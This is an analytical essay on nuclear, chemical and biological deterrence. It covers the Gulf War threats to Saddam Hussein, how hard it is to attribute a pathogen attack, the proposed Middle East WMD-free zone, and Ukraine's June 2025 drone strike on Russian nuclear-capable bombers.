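Iraqi records captured in 2003 confirm that Saddam feared an American nuclear strike, but they make it less clear how much Baker's warning deterred him. In a talk summarised in The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* (2010), David Palkki, who helped to run the American archive of these records, described how Iraq rehearsed evacuating parts of Baghdad, dispersed the Republican Guard and studied the effects of nuclear strikes. But Saddam thought the United States might use nuclear weapons simply because he had invaded Kuwait. A threat deters a state by making it expect a worse outcome if it attacks than if it holds back, so the more Saddam expected a nuclear strike in any case, the less Baker's warning could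 add. The warning may still have had some effect. Palkki also says, in Trench Art's *Saddam Hussein Seriously Feared a U.S. Nuclear Strike During the Gulf War*, that there is "no smoking gun" but that Saddam clearly feared nuclear retaliation.

It isn't certain that Saddam understood the warning. Buch and Sagan report that after his capture he claimed not to know that Baker's threats had anything to do with chemical weapons. Baker, however, has said that Saddam recalled the substance of the Geneva statement when interrogators asked why he had held back. Neither account deserves much weight. But the letter, at least, was in newspapers around the world before the war began, and Iraqi intelligence got much of its information from the American press.

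The threat to the regime has a similar problem. According to Palkki, Saddam believed that Washington had wanted to topple him since the late 1970s. Buch and Sagan add that Baker had already threatened regime change if Iraq stayed in Kuwait, so Saddam had less to lose by also using the weapons. They also note that he set fire to the Kuwaiti oil fields, which Bush's letter had expressly forbidden. This is good evidence that he did not believe every warning, but weaker evidence that he doubted the threatened response to an anthrax attack, because a leader could reasonably expect a milder punishment for burning oil than for killing the population of Riyadh.

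Some analysts thought the weapons did not work. A Scud warhead falls at nearly a mile per second and has to release its contents as a fine cloud a fraction of a second before it hits the ground, or the soil absorbs most of them. The CIA reported in January 1991 that Iraq had not mastered the fuses. Iraqi missile officials were reportedly considering letting American Patriot missiles intercept the Scuds to scatter the agent. UN inspectors who examined the biological bombs after the war thought heat and pressure would have destroyed almost everything inside. But these defects could explain Iraq's restraint only if Saddam knew about them. Kamel told him in January 1991 that everything was ready, and Saddam assured his advisers that his chemical arsenal was "200 times" more powerful than in the war with Iran.

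Saddam told his interrogators that he was keeping the weapons to defend Iraq itself, and that the coalition stopped before it threatened Baghdad. This explanation fits the recordings best, and they are especially strong evidence because he made his remarks before anyone knew how the war would end. Golov (2013), also working from captured records, concludes in *Deterrence in the Gulf War* that American and Israeli deterrence played only a minimal role. Palkki says instead that deterrence succeeded for several reasons at once. They disagree partly over what counts as deterrence, since a leader who saves his worst weapons for the last moment presumably expects bad consequences if he uses them sooner.

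Duelfer writes in *Finding the Truth* that senior Iraqis, for their part, believed their chemical and biological weapons had helped deter the United States from removing the regime in 1991. The United States had other reasons to stop, including a UN mandate centred on Kuwait and Arab allies who had not agreed to conquer Iraq. Some people on each side therefore ended the war believing their own threats had worked, but the fighting never reached the point at which either belief would have been tested.

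### Calculated ambiguity and the commitment trap

American officials came to call Baker's method "calculated ambiguity". It means deliberately leaving an enemy unsure whether a chemical or biological attack would bring a nuclear response. Asked in February 1991 what he would do, Bush said he preferred to leave Saddam with a "very fuzzy interpretation". This ambiguity makes the enemy consider the worst case, while the government avoids the political damage of an open nuclear threat and can still choose a conventional reply.

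In 2000, Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, described the main danger of using nuclear threats to deter a chemical or biological attack, which he called the commitment trap. If the enemy attacks anyway, the president who made the threat has to carry it out or show that American threats are empty. He may therefore use nuclear weapons in a case where he would not otherwise have considered them. Baker increased this danger by telling Aziz that his words were not a threat but a promise.

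A nuclear threat can make a chemical attack less likely and still raise the risk of nuclear use. Suppose, using invented numbers, that without a threat the chance of a chemical attack is 20 percent and the chance of a nuclear reply to it is 1 percent. The overall chance of nuclear use is then 0.2 percent. If the threat cuts the chance of an attack to 10 percent, but a president who has made it would follow through one time in five, the chance of nuclear use rises tenfold, to 2 percent. Whether the threat is worth making depends on how bad the chemical attacks would have been and how bound a president really feels by a hint of nuclear retaliation.

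A vague threat binds a president less than an explicit one, as defenders of ambiguity can argue, but it may also deter less for that reason. If the president secretly decides not to carry out the threat, as Bush did, much of the nuclear risk is removed, but American credibility still suffers if the enemy defies the threat. Buch and Sagan quote Brent Scowcroft, Bush's national security adviser: "It is bad practice to threaten something you have no intention of carrying out."

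### American and Indian doctrine

The Pentagon had begun to widen the role of nuclear weapons before the Gulf War, which it could then cite as an example. The MERIP article, by two Greenpeace researchers who opposed the change, traces it through official papers. In March 1990 the Joint Chiefs of Staff cited "increasingly capable Third World threats" as a reason to keep nuclear weapons. After the war, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney told the military to plan nuclear operations against states that had or were developing weapons of mass destruction. By April 1993, the Joint Chiefs' published doctrine made deterring the use of any such weapon a purpose of the nuclear arsenal. In a war game in July 1995, the American side answered a biological attack on its aircraft carriers and on Saudi Arabia with a nuclear strike on Baghdad.

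Three months before that game, Washington had renewed a 1978 pledge not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which included Iraq. General Lee Butler, who had overseen the early planning for such targets as head of US Strategic Command, later turned against the idea. The Nautilus Institute quotes him calling nuclear retaliation for chemical or biological attack "outmoded" and arguing that conventional retaliation would be more proportionate and kill fewer civilians.

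Later administrations repeatedly changed their positions on which non-nuclear attacks might bring a nuclear response. In its 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear states that kept their obligations under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. If such a state attacked with chemical or biological weapons, it would face a devastating conventional response instead. The administration reserved the right to revise this promise as biological weapons advanced, but not for chemical weapons. In 2018, the first Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons after "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks", including attacks on civilians, infrastructure or nuclear command systems. In 2022, the Biden administration spoke of deterring a "narrow range" of high-consequence non-nuclear strategic attacks, which it did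 not list. Both administrations kept the basic pledge to non-nuclear states.

India has pledged never to use nuclear weapons first, but in January 2003 its cabinet announced that India would "retain the option" of nuclear retaliation after a "major attack" with biological or chemical weapons on India, or on Indian forces anywhere. India had joined the treaties banning both kinds of weapon, so it could not lawfully reply in kind. The cabinet did not define a major attack. It also did not say how sure India would have to be about who was responsible, which could matter a great deal if a militant group released a pathogen and New Delhi suspected that Pakistan had supplied it.

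Other nuclear powers have moved in the same direction, including Russia in 2024. Wan, in *Weapons of Mass Destruction*, finds that some have widened their policies to cover non-nuclear strategic attacks, and worries that this adds so much to the ambiguity that nobody can manage the risk.

### Why a pathogen is harder to deter than a missile

Iraq was an easy case in one respect. If an Al Hussein missile had spread anthrax over Riyadh, everyone would have known who fired it. A simple inequality shows how much depends on that. A threat of retaliation deters an attacker only if

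a × r × C > G

where a is the chance that the victim correctly identifies the attacker, r is the chance that the victim then retaliates, C is the cost of that retaliation to the attacker, and G is what the attacker expects to gain. All four are the attacker's own estimates, which may be badly wrong, as Saddam's often were.

Suppose an attack would bring a gain of 20 units and retaliation would bring a loss of 100. If the attacker used a missile, radar and satellites might raise the probability of identifying the attacker, a, to about 0.95. If the probability that the victim then retaliates, r, is 0.8, the expected loss is 76, which exceeds the gain. With a pathogen, a might be 0.2, and r might fall to 0.5 because the victim would probably hesitate longer over doubtful evidence. The expected loss would then be 10, which is less than the gain.

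A more severe threat may not deter more. Suppose the victim threatens nuclear retaliation, which raises C to 400. Few leaders would use nuclear weapons on the strength of a disputed laboratory report, so r might drop to 0.1. The expected cost would then be only 8, and the nuclear threat would deter slightly less than the conventional one it replaced.

The Iraqi case reveals two omissions in the inequality. First, C should count only harm beyond what the attacker would suffer anyway. A dictator on the verge of defeat has little left to lose, and the CIA warned in 1991 that Saddam might use biological weapons to shock the coalition into a ceasefire if he thought his position hopeless. Second, the inequality ignores false blame. A state that expects to be punished for an outbreak it did not cause has less to gain from restraint, as did Saddam if he expected a nuclear strike regardless.

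Yassif, Korol and Kane, in the essay collection edited by Paxton, propose better attribution and firmer accountability, which would raise a, r and C. The alternative is to lower G with vaccines, detectors and protective equipment, so that an attack achieves little. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley doubts that this can be the main policy. She argues that biological defences are generally weak, and that a government that relies on them to discourage attack may reveal its weakness and encourage one.

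### Natural outbreak, accident or attack

A government has to establish that a chemical or biological attack has happened before it asks who was responsible, and it can get this wrong even when the suspected weapon is a missile. After the first Scuds hit Israel on 18 January 1991, an Israeli civil defence team reported traces of nerve agent because of a false reading from a missile's fuel tank. An American airborne division logged the report at 5:32 that morning, and a retraction followed shortly after six. Israel had hinted at a nuclear reply to this kind of attack, and for about half an hour some of the people involved believed that one had happened.

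Doubt about the cause of a disease outbreak can last for years, as it did after Sverdlovsk. Bayes' rule, the standard way of revising a probability in light of new evidence, shows why. In an example with illustrative inputs, investigators of an unexplained outbreak start with a 70 percent chance of a natural cause, 20 percent for a laboratory accident and 10 percent for an attack. They then find signs of genetic engineering, which would be very rare in a natural outbreak and more common after an accident or an attack. To get the revised probabilities, they multiply each starting probability by the chance of seeing such signs given that cause, then divide by the sum of the products, 0.127.

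| Cause | Starting probability | Chance of seeing signs of engineering | Product | Revised probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 0.06 |
| Accident | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.060 | 0.47 |
| Attack | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.060 | 0.47 |

The evidence nearly rules out a natural cause and leaves an accident and an attack equally likely. Before considering the evidence, we would have judged an attack half as likely as an accident, but an attack was twice as likely to produce these signs.

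The starting probabilities matter as much as the laboratory work. In a military crisis, a worried government might start with a 50 percent chance of a natural cause, 20 percent of an accident and 30 percent of an attack. The same signs of engineering would then raise its estimate for an attack to 73 percent. Two governments could read the same report in good faith and reach opposite conclusions, and the one that already expected war would be more alarmed.

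More evidence can break the tie. Suppose the disease appeared in three distant cities on the same day, and the chance of this is 5 percent for a natural outbreak, 2 percent for an accident and 40 percent for an attack. Starting from the probabilities in the table, the probability of an attack rises to 94 percent. The government still has to identify the attacker. If it thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its main suspect would be responsible for any attack, the probability that this suspect caused the outbreak is only about 56 percent.

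Finding no engineering would not rule out an attack either. Nothing in Iraq's declarations suggests that the anthrax in its bombs was engineered. With the original starting figures, this finding lowers the probability of an attack only from 10 percent to about 5 percent.

### What AI changes

AI can help investigators compare a pathogen's genome with far more samples than people could. In 2020 Ethan Alley and colleagues trained a neural network to identify the laboratory that built a piece of engineered DNA from habits in its design. It picked the right laboratory from more than 1,300 about 70 percent of the time. But the samples came from a public repository, where scientists had no reason to disguise their work. In the Atlantic Council's *AI is the next major biodefense tech priority* (2026), the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, a group of former senior American policymakers, calls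 for investment in AI-enabled microbial forensics and attribution.

The same Commission describes why identifying the source of an engineered pathogen is getting harder. Language models can give meaningful guidance throughout the engineering process, and biological design tools can create molecules that have never existed in nature. Signs of engineering once narrowed the suspects to a few well-funded laboratories. That list grows as more people become able to do the work, and a strain designed with a widely available tool may have few features that link it to a particular laboratory.

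Generous and colleagues add that an attacker could use AI to spread disinformation that hides its role. Forged laboratory records and many plausible rival theories might be enough to make allies doubt the evidence, which would lower r even if the victim's own scientists were sure. Generous and colleagues offer this as a possibility and do not estimate how likely it is.

Better genetic tracing would raise *a* most when the question is who made the strain. It would help much less in telling an accident from an attack, because the genome would be the same whether someone released the pathogen on purpose or it escaped after a worker forgot to replace a filter.

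## The proposed Middle East zone free of all weapons of mass destruction

In April 1990, President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt proposed that all the states of the Middle East give up nuclear, chemical and biological weapons together. In practice, Israel would give up its nuclear weapons in exchange for Arab states giving up their chemical and biological ones. Negotiators call this issue linkage, because a deal on one matter depends on a deal on another. Diplomats have pursued Mubarak's idea for 36 years, longer than any other attempt to bargain over all three kinds of weapon at once, but governments have not agreed on a treaty.

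### Chemical weapons as an answer to Israel's bomb

Egypt and Iran first proposed a Middle Eastern zone in 1974, for nuclear weapons only. Outsiders believe Israel is the only state in the region with nuclear weapons. Israel neither confirms nor denies this. The Times of Israel's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of weapons* quotes the country's decades-old statement that it will not be "the first to introduce nuclear weapons into the Middle East."

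Chemical weapons entered the argument in the late 1980s, when Western governments were pressing for a global ban. At a conference in Paris in January 1989, Arab governments objected to renouncing chemical weapons while Israel kept nuclear ones. Chemical weapons gave them some way to retaliate against Israel, though they were no match for nuclear weapons. They were also one of the few things Israel badly wanted Arab governments to give up, and giving them up for nothing would have left those governments with little to bargain with.

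In early April 1990 Saddam Hussein threatened to burn half of Israel with chemical weapons if it attacked Iraq. Mubarak proposed the zone within weeks. His proposal called for verification and equal obligations on every state in the region, and it put Iraqi nerve gas and Israeli nuclear warheads into the same negotiation.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a global ban, still opened for signature in January 1993. Egypt refused to sign, Syria did not join until 2013, and Israel signed but did not ratify. Several other Arab states signed at once, so the Arab position was never as united as Egypt wanted.

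### Peace first or disarmament first

At the signing in Paris, Israel's foreign minister, Shimon Peres, spoke in favour of a regional zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, with mutual verification. But Israel insisted that the zone come at the end of a peace process, after its neighbours had recognised it and stopped threatening it.

One reason was that Israel relied on nuclear weapons both to offset Arab chemical weapons and to insure against a conventional war, which a small country might lose. Arab states would still have their tanks and aircraft if they destroyed all their chemical weapons. Israeli officials also distrusted treaties that their neighbours had signed. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which all but five members renounce nuclear weapons, and inspectors discovered after the 1991 war that it had been running a secret bomb programme.

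Arab governments replied that "peace first" had no deadline and let Israel decide when its neighbours had met the condition. In the meantime, they argued, Israel would negotiate over occupied land while keeping its nuclear monopoly. Egypt could point out that it had made peace in 1979 and had seen no progress on the nuclear question since. Israel answered that peace had to include everyone, which in the 1990s meant Syria, Iraq and Iran as well.

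The two sides tried to resolve this in the Arms Control and Regional Security talks, which grew out of the Madrid peace conference and began in 1992. Israel, the Palestinians and thirteen Arab states took part. Syria and Lebanon stayed away, and nobody invited Iran, Iraq or Libya, so the states that worried Israel most were missing. Israel wanted to begin with modest military measures to build trust, and negotiators made good progress on texts about avoiding incidents at sea and giving notice of large exercises. Egypt wanted the nuclear issue on the agenda from the start. By 1995 this dispute had ended the talks, and the texts never took effect, even though nobody objected to them much.

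### The 1995 bargain

The NPT had an initial term of 25 years, and in 1995 its members met to decide whether to extend it. The United States wanted to make it permanent, but Arab states were reluctant to give up their leverage over a treaty that Israel had not joined. To win them over, the United States, Britain and Russia sponsored a resolution calling for a Middle East zone free of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and their delivery systems. The members made the treaty permanent without a vote.

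Linking the proposed zone to the treaty worked at the time, in that Arab states accepted a permanent treaty they would probably have resisted otherwise. But their concession took effect immediately, while what they were promised in return depended on Israel, which had made no commitment.

In 2010 the NPT members agreed to hold a conference on the zone in 2012, but the United States called it off in November 2012. Israeli and Arab diplomats met in Switzerland over the following two years to discuss an agenda, and again disagreed about whether to link the zone to other security issues. Israel wanted to discuss regional security in general, including conventional arms, while Arab states wanted to discuss only weapons of mass destruction. In 2015 the dispute prevented agreement on other subjects too. The United States, Britain and Canada rejected a plan for a new conference, and the month-long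 NPT review ended with no agreed document on anything, including nuclear disarmament elsewhere in the world.

Meanwhile, the Arab states had less left to trade. Libya gave up its chemical and nuclear programmes in 2003 in return for normal relations with the West and an end to sanctions. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Neither got anything from Israel. Syria also shows a danger of linkage, because a government that keeps an arsenal partly as a bargaining chip can still use it, as Syria's did on its own people.

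Divsallar (2026), in *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Trends in the Middle East*, attributes most of the region's past successes to close cooperation among outside powers, citing Syria's chemical disarmament and the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. Each dealt with one kind of weapon in one country.

### A conference without Israel

In December 2018 the Arab states took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where they could win a vote without Israeli or American consent. The Assembly decided that a conference should meet every year until it finished a treaty, and the first session was held in November 2019. The conference's 24 members are the Arab League states, Iran and Israel.

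Israel has not attended the UN conference on the zone. At the 2025 session, the other members named its absence as a key challenge and noted that the United States was the only invited observer that had never attended, according to the United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025). Divsallar argues that Israel considers its present nuclear policy a success and sees only drawbacks in nuclear disarmament, but that this might change if Israel came to believe a zone would deal with Iran's nuclear programme. GCSP's *A Comprehensive Israeli Concept for a WMD/DVs-Free Zone in the Middle East/Gulf* (2018) likewise treats the problem as one involving Israel, Egypt and Iran, whereas earlier diplomacy was mostly a dispute between Israel and Egypt.

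The members who do attend have not agreed on how they would check one another's compliance. In 2025 some wanted a standing body that could send fact-finding missions when one state suspected another of cheating, while others said the idea needed more study. Many stressed that the additional protocol, which gives inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) wider access, was voluntary. The IAEA and the organisation that inspects chemical weapons sites both sent representatives to the session. The Biological Weapons Convention, which has only a small support unit instead of an inspectorate, was not represented, and the members recorded their disappointment.

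Negotiators also have to decide when a treaty would take effect, which *Prospects for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Middle East* (2026) lists among the obstacles. Waiting for Israel to join would give it a veto, but a treaty that took effect without Israel would mostly bind states that have already renounced nuclear weapons under the NPT.

Egypt has continued to pursue the nuclear part of the proposal separately. In September 2026, the IAEA's general conference adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for safeguards (the agency's inspections and accounting) at all nuclear facilities in the region, according to Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026).

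When the seventh session opened in New York on 16 November 2026, its president, Omar Al Kathiri of Oman, was still appealing to states that had not yet taken part, Al-Manar (2026) reported. Some of the governments attending had been attacking each other. According to Kuwait News (2026), Kuwait's ambassador named Israel's undeclared arsenal and the doubts about Iran's nuclear programme as the two main dangers, and condemned Iranian attacks on his country. ABNA24's *Iran's UN envoy criticizes Western double standards over nuclear non-proliferation* reported that Iran's envoy blamed Israel's refusal to join the NPT and denounced neighbours that had lent territory and bases for the American and Israeli strikes on Iran. Bahrain backed a binding treaty and accused Iran of resuming missile and drone attacks that month, the Indian newspaper Madhyamam (2026) reported.

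All three governments say they want the zone. But the attacks they complained about involved conventional weapons, which a ban on weapons of mass destruction would not cover, except perhaps missiles counted as delivery systems.

Divsallar thinks that AI and other new military technology could raise or lower the demand for weapons of mass destruction. A state that can quickly improve its conventional forces may see less need for such weapons, while one that falls behind may decide that its conventional forces no longer deter anyone and look for weapons that do. Divsallar reports that military elites in several Middle Eastern states have debated what nuclear weapons might add to their conventional forces, though no government has changed its official position. The negotiations on the zone do not directly cover AI or the other new military technology.

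States in the zone can also get nuclear protection from outside it. In September 2025 Pakistan's defence minister said that his country's nuclear capabilities "will be made available" to Saudi Arabia under a new defence pact. Few details of the pact are public, but because Pakistan is outside the proposed zone, Israel could give up all its warheads and still face a neighbour with a nuclear guarantor. Some members of the conference have suggested engaging with states outside the region that do not belong to the NPT.

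### The "poor man's atomic bomb"

The Arab position in 1989 rested partly on the idea that chemical or biological weapons can stand in for nuclear ones. The Washington Institute's 1991 paper on biological weapons in the Middle East took its title, *The Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, from the usual phrase for this idea. If the idea is right, states that cannot get nuclear weapons would be expected to turn to cheaper chemical or biological ones.

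Horowitz and Narang (2014), in *Poor Man's Atomic Bomb?*, tested statistically whether nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are substitutes, so that a state with one wants the others less, or complements, which states tend to seek together. They collected data on which countries had pursued or possessed chemical and biological weapons over time, and compared these with the record on nuclear weapons. They found that the weapons were generally complements at the stage of pursuit, since a state seeking one was more likely to be seeking another. Once a state acquired nuclear weapons, however, it became less interested in the other kinds and in some cases gave them up.

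The popular phrase may still be partly right, because that last finding is what one would expect if chemical and biological weapons were a stopgap. But the finding rests on very few cases, since only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States fit the pattern, but the Soviet Union does not, because it already had a huge nuclear arsenal when it expanded its biological programme.

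*The myth of the "poor man's atomic bomb"* (Poor Toulabi, 2023) re-examined the dataset and found that confused concepts, misread sources and a bias towards US government accusations had inflated the number of programmes. Such accusations can be badly wrong. Western governments long suspected Libya of having a biological weapons programme, but British and American experts who inspected the country after its 2003 announcement found that it had none, according to Poor Toulabi's 2021 dissertation.

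Errors of this kind could exaggerate the link between weapons or even create one. In an invented example, four of ten states seeking nuclear weapons also have chemical programmes, compared with twenty of a hundred other states. The nuclear seekers are therefore twice as likely to have one, at 40 percent against 20. If Washington wrongly accuses three more nuclear seekers of having chemical programmes because it already distrusts them, the group's recorded rate rises to 70 percent even though no country has changed its behaviour. Nuclear seekers then look three and a half times as likely as other states to have a chemical programme.

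Poor Toulabi also argues that phrases such as "poor man's atomic bomb" lead analysts to see the spread of these weapons as inevitable, especially among non-Western states. That may well be true of Western analysts, but Arab governments themselves presented chemical weapons as an answer to Israel's nuclear weapons, so the idea can't be dismissed in the Middle East.

Cross and Carus, who are sceptical of a biological arms race, cite Poor Toulabi in denying that states use biological weapons as a substitute for nuclear ones. They call biological weapons "at best complementary", meaning that a state could use both kinds together for greater effect. Horowitz and Narang use the word in a different sense. States may also seek several weapons at once simply out of fear, without planning to combine them.

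If states treat these weapons as substitutes, banning one kind will push them towards the others, and Mubarak was right to want a ban on all of them. If fear drives all the programmes, Israel has the better argument, because a treaty that leaves that fear in place will probably not last. The statistics are weak evidence for either view because they depend heavily on how someone coded a handful of secret programmes.

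### A package deal in numbers

Linking the two kinds of weapons can make sense even if they are poor substitutes for each other, so long as each side wants the other's weapons gone. Suppose side A has nuclear weapons and side B has biological ones. Each would lose 5 units of security by giving up its own weapons and gain 8 if the other side gave up its weapons.

| Deal | Result for A | Result for B |
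|---|---|---|
| A gives up nuclear weapons only | −5 | +8 |
| B gives up biological weapons only | +8 | −5 |
| Both give up their weapons | +3 | +3 |
| Both agree, but A is only 60% sure that B has complied | −0.2 | +3 |

Separate talks fail because each single-weapon deal would leave one side worse off, and that side will refuse it. Combining the two deals leaves both sides better off by 3, which is a strong argument for linking them.

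The last row is a problem because biological disarmament is hard to confirm when the same laboratories can make vaccines. If A thinks there is only a 60 percent chance that B's disarmament is real, its expected gain falls to 0.6 × 8, or 4.8, which is less than the 5 it gives up. A then rejects the whole deal, including the nuclear part, even if inspectors could have checked that part reliably. To accept, A would have needed to be at least 62.5 percent sure.

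A figure of 60 percent is not especially pessimistic for a region. Suppose ten states might be hiding something, and A gains only if none of them is. If A is 95 percent confident that any one state is hiding nothing, its confidence in all ten is 0.95 to the tenth power, or just under 60 percent. Syria gives Israel a reason to be less than 95 percent confident. Inspectors supervised the destruction of Syria's declared chemical stockpile, and international investigators later found that Syrian forces had used sarin again in 2017.

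Linking another issue might make the package acceptable to A. B still expects to gain 3, so it could offer A something else worth 1, such as a border settlement, leaving A with +0.8 and B with +2. But the offer would not prove that B was honest, because if B cheated and kept its biological weapons, it would come out with +7 and be just as willing to make the same offer.

Israel's demand for peace can be read in the same way. If its nuclear weapons also protect it from conventional attack, its loss from giving them up might be 12 instead of 5. The package would then leave Israel 4 worse off even with perfect inspections, and adding a peace settlement worth 6 would leave it 2 better off. On this reading, Israel wants a bigger package than Egypt does. They also disagree about who should deliver first, and after 1995 Arab governments have good reason not to go first again.

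Linkage does harm when it ties in measures that would have passed alone. The arithmetic does not show that it prevented a nuclear deal, since A would have refused that deal even without linkage. But states could have agreed to give notice of military exercises without negotiating over Israel's warheads, and the 1990s talks still lost that measure. Divsallar suggests that members of the present conference consider agreements to notify one another and exchange data about nuclear, chemical and biological activities, which some of them could start without Israel. Such measures are not guaranteed to work, since the confidence-building arrangements that Iran and the Gulf states already had did not help to calm the wars of 2025 or 2026.

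## Ukraine's drone attack on Russian nuclear bombers, June 2025

On 1 June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with small conventional drones, each carrying about three kilograms of explosive. The drones destroyed about a dozen aircraft, most of them bombers that can carry nuclear missiles. Russia replied with conventional weapons only, and there are several quite different explanations for its restraint.

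### How the drones reached the bases

The Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) prepared Operation Spiderweb for about a year and a half. Its agents smuggled drone parts into Russia, assembled more than a hundred quadcopters and hid them under the roofs of wooden cabins, a common cargo on Russian roads. Hired Russian drivers hauled the cabins towards five air bases. The drivers seem to have known nothing about the drones, and in September 2026 a Moscow court released four of them for lack of evidence. Near each base, a caller told the driver where to stop. The roof then opened by remote control and the drones flew out.

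One truck carrying drones stopped about 7 kilometres from Belaya, a Siberian base about 4,300 kilometres from Ukraine. Other drones struck Olenya, near Murmansk, and Ivanovo, north-east of Moscow. At Dyagilevo, near Ryazan, the drones burned only grass. The munitions meant for the fifth base, Ukrainka in the Far East, exploded on the way, according to Janes' *Operation Spiderweb* (2025), an analysis of satellite imagery.

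The bombers were easy targets. Starchak (2025), in *Ukraine's Drone Attack on Russia's Strategic Aviation Has Broader Implications*, explains that heavy bombers need a 3,000-metre runway and that only four Russian airfields were suitable as permanent bases. After drones struck the main base at Engels in 2022 and again in March 2025, commanders moved some of the aircraft to Belaya and Olenya and parked them close together in the open. The defence minister had promised shelters only in July 2024, and nobody had built any. Starchak attributes this exposure partly to an old assumption among Russian planners that nobody would attack nuclear bombers, for fear of a nuclear reply.

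### How far AI was involved

Some commentators described the drones as fully autonomous, but Weaver (2025), in *Walking Into Spiderwebs*, found nothing to support this. Weaver, a computer security researcher who also builds cheap autonomous drones, worked mainly from videos that Ukraine released. The videos suggest that the drones used ArduPilot, a free autopilot program for hobbyists, as 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* also reported. The program flew each drone to a preset point near the parked aircraft. A human pilot then seems to have steered it into a bomber using live video, probably sent over Russia's own mobile phone network. The drones flew at about 10 metres per second, although their frames can reach 40, which is consistent with a pilot having to fly slowly because the video was delayed.

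The SBU described AI as a backup. It said that drones that lost their signal continued along a programmed route with the help of AI algorithms and set off their warheads at the designated target (Euromaidan Press, *Spiderweb operation*). Ukraine reportedly trained the recognition software on old Tu-22M3 bombers in an aviation museum. Grey Dynamics' *Operation Spiderweb* describes a larger role for AI and suggests that the drones hovered while a slow onboard computer finished its calculations. Hovering caused by a slow video link would look much the same, so the footage cannot show which explanation is correct.

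Under either interpretation, people had chosen the bases and the types of aircraft months earlier. AI probably made the attack harder to jam, but Ukraine could have carried out most of it without AI.

That may not be true of the next such attack. Weaver estimates that the electronics for full autonomy would cost about $200 per drone. An attacker whose drones needed no pilot or data link could launch twenty at once and use fixed-wing aircraft, which are hard for a person to steer but could fly perhaps 50 kilometres. Guards would have seconds to react, and cutting off the local phone network would not help them. However, parked bombers are unusually easy targets for any drone because they are large, thin-skinned and visible from space. Mobile missile launchers and submarines are much harder to find.

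### Counting the damage

On the first anniversary of the attack, the SBU repeated Ukraine's claim from the first week that 117 drones had hit 41 aircraft and caused more than $7 billion in damage, according to Censor.NET's *Anniversary of the "Spider’s Web" special operation*. President Volodymyr Zelenskyy said that half of the 41 were beyond repair. Russia admitted only that some aircraft had caught fire at two bases.

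Western officials gave lower figures for aircraft destroyed. A senior NATO official said 40 aircraft were damaged, including 10 to 13 destroyed (Novaya Gazeta Europe, *NATO says Ukrainian drone operation destroyed 10 to 13 Russian planes*, 2025). Two US officials estimated that the drones had hit up to 20 and destroyed about 10 (Reuters, *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say*, 2025). The most careful later count, based on satellite images, is in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026). It lists seven Tu-95 heavy bombers and four medium-range Tu-22M3s as destroyed, and one more Tu-95 as reportedly damaged. Ukraine also claimed hits on the Tu-160, Russia's other heavy bomber, but the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Forces Suffer Twin Setbacks* found no sign in images or video that the drones had destroyed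 any.

These estimates differ more on damage than on destruction, because a hole in a wing may be harder to see from space than a burnt-out bomber. The percentages vary even more, because people divided by different totals. Ukraine claimed 34 percent of the cruise missile carriers at Russia's main air bases. StratNews Global's *Germany Says Ukrainian Strike Damaged 10% Of Russia’s Strategic Bombers* reported a German general's figure of about 10 percent of the bomber fleet. The later count gives a similar share for heavy bombers. Its seven aircraft are just over 10 percent of the roughly 67 that Russia had before the attack (52 Tu-95s and 15 Tu-160s).

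Ukraine's number has nevertheless appeared in scholarly work. Wan writes that the attack damaged over 40 strategic bombers, but even Ukraine's total included A-50 radar aircraft, which are not bombers.

### Bombers with two jobs

Ukraine had an ordinary military reason to attack these aircraft. Tu-95s had been launching Kh-101 cruise missiles at Ukrainian cities and power stations for more than three years, and the NATO official said the destroyed aircraft had launched more than 3,000 missiles. Ukrainian videos show some of the bombers with missiles already under their wings.

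The bombers can also carry the Kh-102, the nuclear version of that missile. They are part of Russia's nuclear triad of land-based missiles, submarines and bombers, which can deliver nuclear weapons over intercontinental distances. Because of this entanglement, Ukraine's attack on Russia's conventional bombing campaign also struck its nuclear force.

Russia gradually came to use the same bombers for nuclear and conventional missions. According to Starchak, long-range missiles took over the main nuclear role from bombers in the 1960s. Russian officers later watched the United States use its strategic bombers to fire conventional cruise missiles at Iraq, and Russia did the same in Syria and then in Ukraine. Keeping a separate fleet for nuclear missions would be safer, but Russia builds only about one strategic bomber a year.

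Entanglement also causes trouble for Ukraine. When a Tu-95 fires a cruise missile, Ukraine has to infer from experience that the warhead is conventional, as it always has been so far. Kristensen and colleagues note that Russia has also fired old Kh-55 nuclear cruise missiles with the nuclear warheads removed.

The nuclear warheads were probably not in danger on 1 June. Russian bombers do not normally carry them, and Kristensen and colleagues estimate that Russia keeps about 200 at Engels and Ukrainka and the rest in central storage. The drones destroyed bombers at Belaya and Olenya, but Ukrainka was also a target. If the truck bound for Ukrainka had arrived, drones would have exploded on a base that may hold dozens of nuclear warheads, and Russian officers would have had to work out what the attackers were targeting.

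### How a conventional attack can turn nuclear

Barry Posen developed his Cold War warning about conventional attacks on Soviet radars and submarines in *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), which the Atlantic Council (2021) lists among the most important works on entanglement. The state under attack sees that it has lost part of its nuclear force, and in the confusion of war it may not know how much is left. To protect the rest, it disperses missiles, raises the alert or gives local commanders more freedom to fire. The attacker takes these steps for preparations to use nuclear weapons and now has a reason to hit the nuclear forces on purpose, which neither side wanted when the war began.

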